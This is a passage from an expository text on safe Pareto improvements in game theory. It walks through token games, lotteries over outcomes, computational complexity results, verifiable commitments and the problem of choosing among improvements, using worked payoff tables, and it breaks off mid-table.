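Because the players can treat outcomes one at a time, they can also find safe improvements quickly. For each outcome that the representatives might reach by default, the players ask whether some lottery gives at least one player more and none less. Oesterheld and Conitzer formulate this as a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The program finds the lottery probabilities that maximise the players' total gain without making anyone worse off. For war in the Demand Game, the largest total gain is 8, from −6 to 2. For each peaceful outcome, it is 0.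 The players replace any default outcome that allows a positive gain and keep the rest.

The players could design a more complicated token game, with different actions from those of the base game. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under the isomorphism assumption, this would gain them nothing on average, because for any safe token game, some token copy of the base game gives every player the same average payoff after each possible default outcome. But to build that copy, the players may need to know how likely the representatives are to reach each result in the complicated game, so the complicated game might still be useful to players who don't know these probabilities.

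The players do need to know their payoffs, and these must stay the same when they switch to tokens. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this may fail in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who keeps going wins admiration because they risked their life. A driver who writes "keep going" on a slip of paper, knowing that a coin will settle any clash, has risked nothing and may win no admiration. The token game would then lower the winner's payoff even in a case that the rule was supposed to leave unchanged. A government that wants the desert partly to show other rivals its resolve may have the same problem.

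### Safe in every draw or only on average

By a strict standard, a lottery is better than conflict if every outcome it could select is at least as good for every player as conflict. A weaker standard requires only that each player's average payoff be at least as good, so some draws can leave a player worse off. In the Demand Game, the lottery meets the stricter standard because even the country that loses the toss gets 0 instead of −3.

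Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition for token games requires only the weaker form. Each player's *expected* payoff over the coin flip must, with certainty, be at least as high as the payoff from whatever the representatives would have done by default. A player can still end up worse off than under the default because of how the coin lands.

Suppose two heirs dispute an estate worth 10. Each can insist on 7 or accept 3. If both insist, they go to court, and the costs leave each with 2. If both accept 3, they share the remainder equally and get 5 each. Assume for now that the heirs care only about the average amount of money they receive.

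| | Second heir insists on 7 | Second heir accepts 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **First heir insists on 7** | 2, 2 | 7, 3 |
| **First heir accepts 3** | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

The heirs could replace the lawsuit with a coin toss for the whole estate. Each would get 5 on average, which is more than the 2 each would get in court. But the loser would get 0, which is worse than going to court, so this lottery is safe only on average. If the heirs instead toss a coin between the divisions 7–3 and 3–7, each still gets 5 on average, but the loser now gets 3, so this lottery is safe however the coin lands.

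In a game with this structure, the players can always find a lottery of the second kind. Each heir would rather accept 3 than go to court, so both heirs prefer the two outcomes in which one insists and the other gives way. A lottery between those outcomes can't leave either heir worse off than conflict. The guarantee fails if conflict is better than giving way. Suppose the estate is a single house worth 10 that the heirs cannot share or sell, and a lawsuit still leaves each with 2. An heir who gives way gets 0, so both will certainly sue. The only efficient outcomes give the house to one heir, and every lottery between them leaves the loser worse off than the lawsuit.

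Lotteries can also expose a player to a loss when the default was not a conflict. In the seaway dispute, Sauerberg and Oesterheld replace the outcome worth 5 to the first country and 0 to the second with a draw that gives the full waterway to the first country with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3. The first country's average payoff is still 5, since (2/3) × 8 − (1/3) × 1 = 5, and the second country's rises to 2. But the first country gives up a certain 5 and now has a one-in-three chance of getting −1. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that token games without random draws guarantee exact payoffs, while those with draws guarantee them only on average. They study both because random draws make many more payoffs available.

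The weaker form is enough reason to sign for a player whose payoffs already reflect their attitude to risk. The player may not know how the representatives would have bargained, but knows the odds of a fair coin and can average over the outcomes. The two forms differ more after the draw. An heir who has lost the whole estate on a coin toss would gain 2 by breaking the agreement and going to court, so the agreement must bind even someone who regrets it. An heir who has drawn the smaller share has no reason to break it, because 3 is better than anything the heir could get in court.

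The stricter form also takes less knowledge to verify. The players only have to know how each of them ranks the outcomes, in this case that each heir prefers 3 to 2, whereas the weaker form requires knowing how each player weighs gains against risks. Suppose a risk-averse heir values an amount x at the cube root of x. The lawsuit is then worth about 1.26 to this heir and the coin toss for the whole estate about 1.08, so they would rather sue. The toss between 7–3 and 3–7 is worth about 1.68, and any heir who prefers more money to less will prefer it to the lawsuit.

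### When a lottery over efficient outcomes is inefficient

Even if every outcome in a lottery is efficient, the lottery itself may not be. Suppose two players dispute a prize of size 1 that they can divide however they like, and each values a share x at √x. A player then cares more about getting the first part of the prize than the last. Giving everything to one player is efficient, because any other division takes something away from that player. A fair coin toss for the whole prize gives each player

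½ × √1 + ½ × √0 = 0.5,

while an equal split gives each √0.5, or about 0.71. Both players prefer the split, and so the coin toss is inefficient.

A player whose utility is the square root of their share is indifferent between the coin toss and a certain quarter of the prize, since √0.25 = 0.5. Both players would therefore accept a quarter each in place of the toss, so the risk is as bad for them as losing half the prize. Uneven odds also create a loss. If the first player wins with probability 0.7, the expected utilities are 0.7 for that player and 0.3 for the other. Certain shares of 0.49 and 0.09 would give them the same utilities, leaving 0.42 of the prize to make both better off.

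An inefficient lottery can still be a safe improvement. If conflict would destroy the prize and give both players 0, they gain from the coin toss, though less than they could. But if conflict does little damage, the lottery's inefficiency may cancel the gain. Suppose a short fight leaves each player with 0.36 of the prize, which each values at 0.6. The coin toss is worth only 0.5 to each, so both should prefer to fight, even though every outcome of the toss is efficient and the fight is not. An equal split would still be better for both than either the fight or the toss.

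A lottery is efficient if, for some positive weights w₁ and w₂, every outcome in it maximizes the weighted sum of payoffs w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ over all feasible outcomes. The lottery then also has the maximum sum, because its sum is the average of its outcomes' sums. Any alternative that was better for one player and at least as good for the other would have a higher sum, so no such alternative is feasible. If the game has finitely many outcomes and the players may use any lottery over them, the converse is also true, so such weights exist for every efficient lottery. For two players, this means that the outcomes in an efficient lottery all lie on one straight edge of the efficient frontier.

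The Demand Game passes this test with equal weights. Each peaceful outcome scores 2 and war scores −6, so every lottery over the peaceful outcomes is efficient. With the square-root payoffs, any pair of positive weights gives the highest score to exactly one division of the prize, so every lottery between different divisions is inefficient.

A small change in payoffs can make a lottery over efficient outcomes inefficient. Suppose the two countries could develop the oil jointly when both yield, making mutual yielding worth 1.2 to each instead of 1. All three peaceful outcomes would still be efficient, but a coin toss for the desert would be inefficient because it would give each country an expected payoff of only 1. A lottery between "Aliceland gets the desert" and "both yield" would be efficient. If Aliceland's payoff has a weight of 3 and Bobbesia's a weight of 2, both of those outcomes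 have a weighted sum of 6, while "Bobbesia gets the desert" has only 4.

Risk-averse players who can divide the prize should therefore replace conflict with a fixed division if they can agree on one. Lotteries are more useful when the prize is indivisible or worth more whole than in parts. In the seaway dispute, joint control gives each country 2, while a coin toss for the full waterway gives each 3.5 on average. Joint control is inefficient in this case, and the lottery is better for both countries if each can accept a 50% chance of ending up with −1.

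## Which payoffs a safe lottery can and cannot reach

A lottery can only replace an outcome with payoffs available in the base game, and a safe lottery must leave no player worse off than in the outcome it replaces. These two limits determine what a token game can give the players on average. Players who know how likely each default outcome is, and who accept the risk of regret, can sometimes get more.

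### The feasible set

If a lottery selects each outcome a of the base game Γ with probability pₐ, player i gets Σₐ pₐuᵢ(a) on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer write C(Γ) for the set of all combinations of average payoffs that these lotteries can produce. On a graph with player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis, each outcome is a point, and C(Γ) is the *convex hull* of these points, the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them.

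For the four armed outcomes of the Demand Game, this shape is a triangle with corners at (−3, −3), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Mutual yielding, at (1, 1), is the midpoint of the edge between (2, 0) and (0, 2). That edge is the *efficient frontier*, the set of all efficient points.

A safe replacement for an outcome must lie in the feasible set and be neither to the left of the outcome nor below it. Every point in the triangle meets this condition for war, but only (2, 0) itself meets it for (2, 0).

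### Testing an outcome with a linear program

To test whether some lottery improves on an outcome with payoffs y, the players choose the probabilities pₐ that

maximise Σᵢ (Σₐ pₐuᵢ(a) − yᵢ)

subject to Σₐ pₐ = 1, pₐ ≥ 0 for every outcome a, and Σₐ pₐuᵢ(a) ≥ yᵢ for every player i.

If the maximum is positive, the solution is a lottery that improves on y. This lottery is efficient, because any further improvement would have increased the sum. If the maximum is zero, y is efficient. The program adds up different players' payoffs, but the test doesn't depend on how their units compare. Other positive weights in the sum might lead to a different lottery, but they wouldn't change whether y is efficient.

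If each of two players has 20 actions, they need at most 400 such programs, one for each possible default outcome, with 400 probabilities each. The whole test takes *polynomial time*, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the payoff table. If the players aren't sure whether an outcome is possible, they can include a replacement for it anyway, since it does no harm if the outcome never happens.

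By contrast, the search for a substitute game is NP-complete, because a substitute game replaces whole actions. If "demand, armed" becomes "demand, unarmed", every outcome in that row of the table changes, so a choice that improves one outcome can worsen another. Token games let the players treat each outcome separately. This would make the search easy even without random draws, because the players could compare each default outcome with every cell in the table. A table with 400 cells would require at most 160,000 comparisons.

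### Replacing outcomes one at a time

An example shows why more elaborate token games gain the players nothing on average. Suppose that in one such game, whenever the representatives would have gone to war by default, Aliceland gets the desert a third of the time and Bobbesia gets it otherwise. The countries could instead keep the original moves and replace war with a lottery at the same odds. Either way, in the cases where war would have happened, Aliceland gets 2/3 on average and Bobbesia gets 4/3.

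Oesterheld and Conitzer's general proof works the same way. For each default outcome a, it averages the payoffs of the elaborate game over all cases where the default would have been a. Some lottery produces these averages, because a lottery over lotteries is also a lottery. The averages are at least as good for everyone as a, because the elaborate game was safe in each of those cases. Replacing each outcome a with its lottery gives a token copy of the base game with the same average payoffs as the elaborate game.

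Every average that the players can reach safely therefore has the form

Σₐ P(a) r(a),

where P(a) is the probability that the default ends in a, and r(a) is a feasible payoff combination that is at least as good as a for everyone. For two players, the possible values of r(a) form a convex polygon: the part of the feasible set that is neither left of a nor below it. A weighted sum of convex polygons is another convex polygon, so the safely reachable averages form one as well. If two averages are reachable, so is every compromise between them. Players who agree on a goal, such as making the smallest gain as large as possible, can also find the best safe improvement efficiently.

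Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that players who can credibly reveal their defaults and promise to act on them can achieve exactly as much as players who bargain through representatives in this way. Players who play the token game themselves can achieve less, because a single formula mv + b must apply to all of a player's payoffs.

In the seaway dispute, for example, representatives could replace the naval war with a coin toss worth 3.5 to each country, while countries that bargain for themselves can get at most −4, from the formula 0.6v + 2. The winner of the disputed part must keep at least 5 of a total of at most 7, so the loser's payoff can rise from 0 to at most 2, and b can't exceed 2. For the winner to still get at least 5, m must then be at least 0.6.

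### The price of safety in the Demand Game

Suppose that each country in the Demand Game demands the desert half the time, independently of the other. Each of the four outcomes then has probability 1/4, and the default gives each country (−3 + 2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0 on average.

A safe lottery has to leave the three peaceful outcomes unchanged, and together these contribute (2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75 to each country's average payoff. The countries can replace war with any efficient point (x, 2 − x), where x is between 0 and 2. Aliceland then averages 0.75 + x/4, which is between 0.75 and 1.25, and Bobbesia averages 2 minus that amount.

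If both countries knew these probabilities, they could ignore what the representatives would have done and sign a treaty for a single lottery over the peaceful outcomes. Any such lottery gives each country at least its default average of 0, so Aliceland's average could be anything from 0 to 2. A treaty worth 1.9 to Aliceland and 0.1 to Bobbesia would be better for both than the default, but no safe lottery can match it. The treaty would give Bobbesia only 0.1 on average even in the cases where Bobbesia would have taken the whole desert unopposed.

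The range of safe payoffs shrinks as war becomes less likely. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, war has probability 1/16, and each country gets 0.75 on average by default. The peaceful outcomes contribute 15/16 to each country's average, so a safe and efficient lottery gives Aliceland between about 0.94 and 1.06. A treaty based on the known probabilities could give it anything from 0.75 to 1.25. In both examples, the unsafe range is four times as wide as the safe one.

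The safety requirement limits how the countries can divide the gains, but it doesn't reduce the total in this game, because the payoffs in every peaceful outcome add up to the maximum of 2.

### A game in which safety lowers the total

Oesterheld and Conitzer construct another game in which players must give up some of the total to be safe. One can read its three actions as demanding, yielding and disarming:

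| | Player 2 demands | Player 2 yields | Player 2 disarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands** | −5, −5 | 4, 0 | 10, −100 |
| **Player 1 yields** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 10, −100 |
| **Player 1 disarms** | −100, 10 | −100, 10 | 3, 3 |

Disarming is strictly dominated, so representatives will only demand or yield. If both players disarmed, they would get 6 in total, more than in any other outcome, and they could sign a treaty to do so. But the treaty isn't safe, because a player who would have demanded while the other yielded gets 3 instead of 4. A safe lottery has to leave (4, 0) and (0, 4) unchanged because both are efficient, so the total in those cases stays at 4.

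If the four default outcomes are equally likely, the default again gives each player 0 on average. The best safe lottery that treats the players equally replaces both (−5, −5) and (1, 1) with mutual disarmament. Each player then gets (4 + 0 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5 on average, compared with 3 under the treaty.

The loss from requiring safety is greatest when the representatives never clash and never both yield. Suppose exactly one representative demands, and each is equally likely to do so. Each player then gets 2 on average, whereas the treaty would give each 3. But both possible outcomes are efficient, so no safe lottery improves on the default.

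### What players can reach without exact probabilities

These calculations use exact probabilities for the default outcomes, which players who need an SPI usually don't have. For two-player games, Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore prove a theorem that identifies some safely reachable averages using only the feasible set and the lowest and highest payoffs each player might get by default. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the players can safely reach any improvement on the default average that meets them and may be able to reach others.

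The theorem uses two straight lines. Player 2's line joins the two points on the efficient frontier where player 1 gets its lowest and highest possible default payoffs. Moving an outcome up to this line raises player 2's payoff and leaves player 1's unchanged. Player 1's line joins the two frontier points where player 2 gets its lowest and highest possible default payoffs, and moving an outcome right to this line raises only player 1's payoff.

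In **Case A**, some feasible point gives both players at least their highest default payoff. The players can then safely reach any improvement on the default average that lies on or below either line. They can also safely reach any improvement that is no better for either player than some frontier point that gives both at least their highest default payoff.

The players can reach a point on that part of the frontier by replacing every default outcome with that point. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a *simple* SPI. It amounts to an ordinary agreement on one payoff combination, and it doesn't depend on the assumption that representatives play isomorphic games the same way.

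The players can reach player 2's line by keeping player 1's payoff from each default outcome and raising player 2's payoff to the line. Because the line is straight, the average of the raised points is also on it, directly above the default average. This holds for any probabilities, so the players don't need to know them to carry out the plan, although they can't say in advance which point on the line they will reach.

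In the disarmament game, suppose a player who makes the only demand gets 2 instead of 4. Mutual disarmament is then better for both players than anything that can happen by default, so the game belongs to Case A. Both lines also lie along the frontier, so requiring safety does not rule out any improvement on the default average.

In **Case B**, no feasible point gives both players at least their best default payoff. The theorem then covers only improvements on or below both lines. The original disarmament game is an example, because no lottery gives both players 4.

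In Case B, a default outcome can lie above one of the lines, and moving it to the line would then make a player worse off. The players can raise each outcome to the frontier instead. Because the frontier bulges outward, the average of the raised points is at least as high as the line.

If all four default outcomes of the original disarmament game are possible, player 2's line runs from (−5, 4.3) to (4, 0). The first endpoint comes from a lottery with a 95% chance of (0, 4) and a 5% chance of (−100, 10), the outcome in which only player 1 disarms. Player 1's line runs from (0, 4) to (4.3, −5). The lines cross at about (1.29, 1.29), so if the default gives both players less than that, the theorem guarantees that they can safely reach about 1.29 each. When the four outcomes are equally likely, they can reach 2.5 each. The theorem's figure is much lower because it uses straight lines between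 points on the frontier, and the frontier bulges out beyond those lines.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also claim, as a corollary, that in the Demand Game with only its four armed outcomes, every improvement on the default average has a safe equivalent. The treaty worth 1.9 to Aliceland and 0.1 to Bobbesia is a counterexample. The theorem doesn't support the claim because the lines it requires don't exist in this game. War gives each country −3, and no point on the frontier gives either country less than 0. Extending the frontier to the left until Aliceland's payoff is −3 would mean replacing war with (−3, 5), which no lottery over the four outcomes can produce.

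## What the players must be able to promise and check

A coin toss for the desert helps Aliceland and Bobbesia only if the loser lets the winner have it. Before agreeing to a safe improvement, each country will want to know what the other must promise and how anyone would notice a breach. Some improvements need a promise from only one player, while others need promises from every player and a random draw they all trust.

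In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that are *ex post verifiable*, meaning that the other players or an outside observer can tell from how the game was played whether they were kept. A promise not to send an army is verifiable in this way. But substitute games depend on promises such as "Our negotiator will dread an unarmed clash as much as a war", and observers can't check that from how the game was played. A parliament can publish its negotiator's pay, but the other side must also believe that the pay determines what the negotiator does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think that outsiders can sometimes observe a decision process in this much detail, but not when the decisions are made in the minds of people with a stake in the outcome. Players who act through programs can let the other side read the code, as DiGiovanni and colleagues assume.

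If others can see that a player broke its promise, a court can punish the player, or its reputation can suffer. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider this ex post verifiability close to necessary for any outside enforcement. For enforcement to work, the penalty must also exceed what the player gains by breaking the promise.

### Giving up an action

The simplest promise is not to do something, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call *disarmament* even when there are no weapons. In their example, a contract lawyer negotiates with a layman. Each makes a low, medium or high demand. The lawyer can also hide loopholes in the fine print, which helps her and hurts him. He can protect himself by insisting on a simple contract, but a simple contract is less flexible and so worth less. She does better with loopholes whatever he does, so he expects them and insists on a simple contract. These are the default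 payoffs, with the lawyer's first:

| | Layman demands low | Layman demands medium | Layman demands high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer demands low** | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 6 |
| **Lawyer demands medium** | 4, 3 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **Lawyer demands high** | 6, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose the lawyer promises, in front of everyone they both know, to leave out the loopholes. The layman no longer needs a simple contract, and if he accepts a complicated one, every payoff in the table rises by 1. Their dispute over demands has the same structure as before, so by the isomorphism assumption they make the same demands, and both are better off. Anyone who reads the signed contract can check for loopholes.

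The example needs a small change to its payoffs. In the paper's full table, once the loopholes are gone, the layman gets the same from a simple contract as from a complicated one. Strict dominance then doesn't rule out the simple contract, and if the layman insists on it, the lawyer gets 1 less than by default in every cell. The improvement is safe if complicated contracts are worth slightly more to the layman, as the story suggests they should be.

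Several players can also disarm together, each on the condition that the others do. This isn't always safe. For example, the plain ban on armies in the Demand Game is unsafe.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has any safe disarmament is NP-complete, even when there are only two players and only one of them can give anything up. The problem is still NP-complete if that player wants a guaranteed gain for themselves and doesn't care about the other player.

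Even a specific proposal can be hard to check. The check involves deleting the dominated actions from the games with and without disarmament, then working out whether the two remaining tables match under some renaming of the actions. This is as hard as *graph isomorphism*, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Most computer scientists believe that graph isomorphism is harder than problems with polynomial-time solutions but easier than NP-complete ones. Checking is this hard even if only one player gives up a single action. Limiting how many actions the players may give up makes the search for a proposal no harder than checking one, because few proposals remain. If two players have 40 actions between them and may give up at most two, there are only 820 proposals to check.

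### An improvement that only one player has to promise

A ban sometimes has to come with a further promise that keeps the rest of the bargaining as it was. The two robots that share a resource are an example. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their situation the Complicated Temptation Game. Robot 1 chooses a project and whether to steal the resource, and robot 2 chooses a project and whether to guard it. The payoffs are those of the robots' owners:

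| | Robot 2: project 1, guarding | Robot 2: project 2, guarding | Robot 2: project 1, not guarding | Robot 2: project 2, not guarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: project 1, stealing** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Robot 1: project 2, stealing** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Robot 1: project 1, honest** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Robot 1: project 2, honest** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 5 |

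Stealing strictly dominates honesty for robot 1, and robot 2 then does better by guarding. So by default the robots end up in the four cells at the top left, where the owners want both robots on the same project but disagree about which one.

If owner 1 only forbids theft, robot 2 stops guarding, leaving the four cells at the bottom right. In those cells, project 1 is never worse for owner 1 than project 2, so robot 1 has little reason to compromise. If the robots would have settled on project 2 by default, owner 2's payoff could now drop from 4 to 3.

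Owner 1 can avoid this by promising that robot 1 will be honest and will work on whichever project it would have chosen by default. Owner 2's payoffs in the four new cells are each 1 higher than in the corresponding old ones, so robot 2 has no reason to choose its project differently. Owner 1 gains 1 or 2 in each cell. Owner 2 doesn't have to promise anything, since it is in owner 2's interest for robot 2 to stop guarding.

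Observers can see whether robot 1 steals and which project it works on, but they also need credible evidence of what it would have chosen by default. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original version, owner 1 instead changes the payoffs that robot 1 acts on, and others must be able to verify the new payoffs.

Owner 1 could instead announce that robot 1 will be honest and work on project 1 no matter what. Robot 2's best response is then to join project 1 and stop guarding, which gives owner 1 a payoff of 5. No outcome of the safe improvement gives owner 1 more than 5, and some give only 2 or 3. An owner who is sure that they will move first and that the other side will adapt should therefore prefer the announcement.

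Without that certainty, the announcement is risky for owner 1. Owner 2 loses a payoff of 1 whenever the robots would have settled on project 2, so owner 2 has a motive to prepare for the announcement, for instance by programming robot 2 in advance to guard the resource against any robot that is locked into project 1. If both owners have bound themselves in this way, each gets 0, which is less than in any default outcome. Suppose owner 1 expects a payoff of 4 from the safe improvement and puts the chance of such a collision at c. The expected payoff from the announcement is then 5(1 − c), which is more than 4 only if c is below 20%. The safe improvement never makes owner 2 worse off, so it gives owner 2 no similar motive to resist, though owner 2 might still resist in the hope of a better deal.

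One-sided promises like this are hard to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a safe improvement in which one player's action is a function of their own default action. They assume that the other players ignore their own dominated actions and any actions that the promise rules out, and that these players act as before if their own payoffs have the same structure in the new game.

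Because only the other players' payoffs have to match, there may be several ways to match the old game to the new one, with different results for the player who made the promise. Every such matching must give an improvement, since nobody knows which one the others will follow. When every player's payoffs have to match, checking one matching is enough. Sauerberg and Oesterheld leave open whether a proposed one-sided improvement can always be checked quickly.

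### What a token game requires

A token game requires every player to promise to choose a token and then do what the agreed rule prescribes. A country gains nothing by writing "demand" on a slip of paper if the other side ignores it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld distinguish *pure* token games, in which each token result stands for one outcome of the base game, from *correlated* ones, in which it can stand for a lottery over outcomes.

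The two parties can turn the contract negotiation into a pure token game. They write their demands on slips of paper, then sign a complicated contract without loopholes that reflects them. Each gets exactly 1 more than by default. Because both have promised what kind of contract to sign, it no longer matters whether the layman is indifferent between the two kinds. An observer checks the contract against the slips.

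The players must choose their tokens independently. If Bobbesia could read Aliceland's slip first, it would demand whenever Aliceland had yielded, and the token game would no longer resemble the original. Negotiators in one room can turn over their slips at the same moment. At a distance, they can use a cryptographic commitment, in which each side combines its token with a long random number and publishes a scrambled version that nobody can use to recover the token. Later it publishes both the token and the number, and anyone can repeat the scrambling to check that the result matches. The players must also see both tokens before they act in the base game, so a country whose army has to march before the slips are open can't take part.

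A binding promise matters even where the token game changes nothing. Suppose both slips read "yield". The countries are then supposed to yield and get 1 each, as they would have by default. But each now knows that the other is going to yield, which it wouldn't have known by default, so either could get 2 by sending its army. The countries have less reason to break the agreement when both slips read "demand" and a coin toss decides who gets the desert. If the winner sends its army, the loser gets 0 by yielding and −3 by fighting, so neither side gains by breaking the agreement.

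In other games, the draw gives players a strong incentive to break their promises. One outcome of the seaway lottery gives the first country the full waterway, which is worth 8 to it and −1 to the second. This outcome requires both countries to claim the full waterway. If the second country claims only the disputed part instead, it gets 10 because of international outrage at the first country's claim. The loser of the draw can therefore gain 11 by breaking its promise, and the winner can gain 2 by claiming less than agreed. Everyone can see what each country claims, so a breach is easy to detect, but the penalty must exceed 11 to deter the loser.

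Finally, coordinating must not change what the players are competing for. In Chicken, the winner earns the reward by taking the risk, so switching to a token game can remove what the drivers wanted to win. The players have to judge whether this condition holds from what they know about each other's motives, because they can't guarantee it with a promise and an observer can't check it by watching them play.

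### Checking a random draw

A promise to randomise in private is nearly impossible to check. Suppose Bobbesia promises to demand the desert with probability 1/4, and then demands it. Observers can't tell whether it randomised as promised or ignored the promise. If it made ten demands in ten separate disputes, they would have good reason for suspicion, since the chance of this under the promised odds is about one in a million. But countries seldom fight over the same desert that many times. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore leave out token games in which the players randomise separately, which they say would offer little that joint draws don't.

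With a joint draw, the countries agree in advance which result leads to which outcome, then hold the draw in public before anyone acts. After the draw, each country has one action to take, and any other action is a visible breach. The result must be public for this to work. In many game-theoretic coordination schemes, each player receives a private recommendation, so outsiders could not tell whether the player had followed it.

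The remaining danger is that someone rigs the draw. Countries can guard against this by tossing a coin in front of both delegations. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also point to cryptographic methods, beginning with Manuel Blum's 1983 protocol for tossing a coin by telephone, and to methods that combine random contributions from all players.

The seaway lottery, with its odds of two to one, shows how the combined method works:

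1. Each country chooses 0, 1 or 2 and publishes a scrambled version of its choice.
2. Both countries reveal their numbers.
3. They add the numbers and divide by 3. If the remainder is 0 or 1, the first country gets the waterway. If it is 2, the second country gets it.

If one country picks its number at random, all three remainders are equally likely, whatever the other country does. Each country can therefore guarantee fair odds without trusting the other. The country that reveals last learns the result first and may refuse to reveal its number if it has lost, so the agreement should count a refusal as a loss.

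### When a token game can help

Even with perfect enforcement, many games have no safe token game if the players bargain for themselves, because a single formula mv + b must apply to every payoff v a player can receive and leave efficient outcomes unchanged. If a game has two or more efficient payoff pairs, as the Demand Game does, the only formula that meets these conditions leaves every payoff unchanged.

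If only one outcome is efficient, its rank among a player's payoffs determines whether that player's other payoffs can be raised. Suppose a player can get 0, 3 or 5 by default, and the efficient outcome gives them 3. To raise 0 to 1 and keep 3 fixed, the linear formula must be ⅔v + 1, where v is the default payoff, but this lowers 5 to 4⅓. Raising 5 would lower 0, so all three payoffs must stay the same. If the efficient outcome gives the player 5 instead, the formula 0.8v + 1 keeps 5 fixed and raises 0 to 1 and 3 to 3.4.

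For two-player games with at least two different default payoff pairs, Sauerberg and Oesterheld turn this reasoning into a complete test for token games that preserve the original game's structure and can use lotteries:

- If no default outcome is efficient, such a token game always exists.
- If exactly one payoff pair is efficient, and it gives each player their highest or lowest default payoff, one also exists.
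- If the efficient pair is in the middle of both players' ranges, none exists.
- If it is in the middle of only one player's range, that player's payoffs have to stay fixed. A safe token game exists only if lotteries can raise the other player's payoff, and nobody else's, in every default outcome where that player gets something different from the efficient pair.

In the last case, an improvement can fail because every available lottery that helps one player also helps the other and so distorts how the other bargains. Players can avoid this if they can destroy some of their own payoff, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld show in their later paper on payments. The other player promises to destroy whatever they would have gained. Whenever destruction makes a safe token game possible where there was none before, only one player benefits.

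For any number of players, a linear program can find a correlated token game in polynomial time by solving for the formulas and the lotteries together. There may be no best game, however, because m must stay above zero, and the players can sometimes get as close as they like to the highest possible average without reaching it.

Pure token games require a search. In a two-player game, three default payoff pairs are always enough to determine both formulas, so a computer can try every way of assigning new outcomes to those pairs and check whether the resulting formulas work for the rest. With 20 actions per player, there are at most 400³ (64 million) assignments to try. The search takes polynomial time for a fixed number of players and *quasi-polynomial* time in general, meaning that the time grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

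This seems easy partly because a method's speed is measured relative to the size of the payoff table. Thirty players with two actions each need a table of more than a billion cells, so a method can be fast by that measure and still take very long. If a shorter description lists only the nonzero payoffs, finding a pure token game becomes NP-hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove this using the problem of colouring a network so that linked points have different colours.

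### Acting on revealed defaults

If every player can prove what they would have done, they don't need tokens. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia have each announced that they will follow a forthcoming report by their own experts. They can agree to toss a coin for the desert if both reports recommend demanding it, and otherwise to do what the reports recommend. An observer reads the two reports, watches the toss and checks that each country keeps to the agreement.

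This agreement lets the countries avoid war in the Demand Game because their reports have already settled what each would do. No token game that the countries play for themselves can make war avoidable. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that players can decide in polynomial time whether a safe improvement of this kind exists, with or without lotteries, by checking only whether any possible default outcome can be improved.

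The experts' report is good evidence of the default if they finished and sealed it before anyone proposed the coin toss. If they write it afterwards, an observer can confirm that the country followed it, but not that the experts would have given the same advice without the agreement.

The table compares these mechanisms with those that use representatives. The polynomial-time entries refer to games written out as full payoff tables.

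| Mechanism | Who commits | What others must verify | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up actions | One player or several | Nobody took a forbidden action | NP-complete; checking a given proposal is as hard as graph isomorphism |
| Acting on one's own revealed default | One player | The default is genuine and the action follows from it | NP-hard |
| Pure token game | All players | Players chose tokens independently and took the prescribed actions | Polynomial time for a fixed number of players, otherwise quasi-polynomial |
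| Correlated token game | All players | As for a pure token game, and the draw was fair | Polynomial time |
| Acting on everyone's revealed defaults | All players | Every default is genuine, any draw was fair, and the actions follow from them | Polynomial time |
| Substitute game for representatives | Usually all players | The representatives act on the payoffs in their instructions | NP-complete |
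| Token game for representatives | All players | As for a correlated token game, and the representatives act on the payoffs in their instructions | Polynomial time |

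## Agreeing on the odds of the lottery

Players who can enforce a lottery and check the draw still have to choose its odds. In the Demand Game, both countries prefer a lottery for the desert to war, whatever the odds. But every increase in Aliceland's chance of winning helps Aliceland and hurts Bobbesia, so the two countries rank these safe improvements in opposite orders.

### The SPI selection problem

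Oesterheld and Conitzer call the choice among safe improvements the *SPI selection problem*. It can arise without lotteries. In the original Demand Game, only one substitute game improves on the default, the one in which both countries disarm, so the countries have nothing to argue about. They then imagine a second kind of unarmed demand. If both leaders use it, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully and gets 2 while Bobbesia gets 0, instead of 1 each. The countries can build another safe substitute game around this demand, but Aliceland prefers the new game and Bobbesia prefers the old one.

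A player can know that two SPIs are safe without estimating how likely each outcome is, but it may need that estimate to choose between them. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a case in which one SPI mostly improves on war and another mostly improves on the three peaceful outcomes. Suppose the first adds 4 to a country's payoff from war, and the second adds 0.5 to its payoff from each peaceful outcome. A country that puts the chance of war at w expects to gain 4w from the first and 0.5(1 − w) from the second, so it should prefer the first if w is above 1/9.

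Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this difficulty is real, but argue that players can benefit from SPIs without resolving it. A player can instruct its representative to go along with any SPI the other side picks, as long as that SPI can't be safely improved further. In the Demand Game, the worst lottery a compliant Bobbesia could face always gives the desert to Aliceland, but even then Bobbesia gets 0 from a clash instead of −3. If both players comply, neither picks an SPI, so the instruction must also name a fallback, such as a fair coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this a lesser problem.

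However, if Aliceland knows that Bobbesia will comply, it has no reason to offer good odds. Suppose each country either insists on a lottery that always gives it the desert or complies with the other's choice. Two compliant countries toss a fair coin, and two insistent ones go to war. If their representatives clash, the countries get these payoffs:

| | Bobbesia insists | Bobbesia complies |
|---|---|---|
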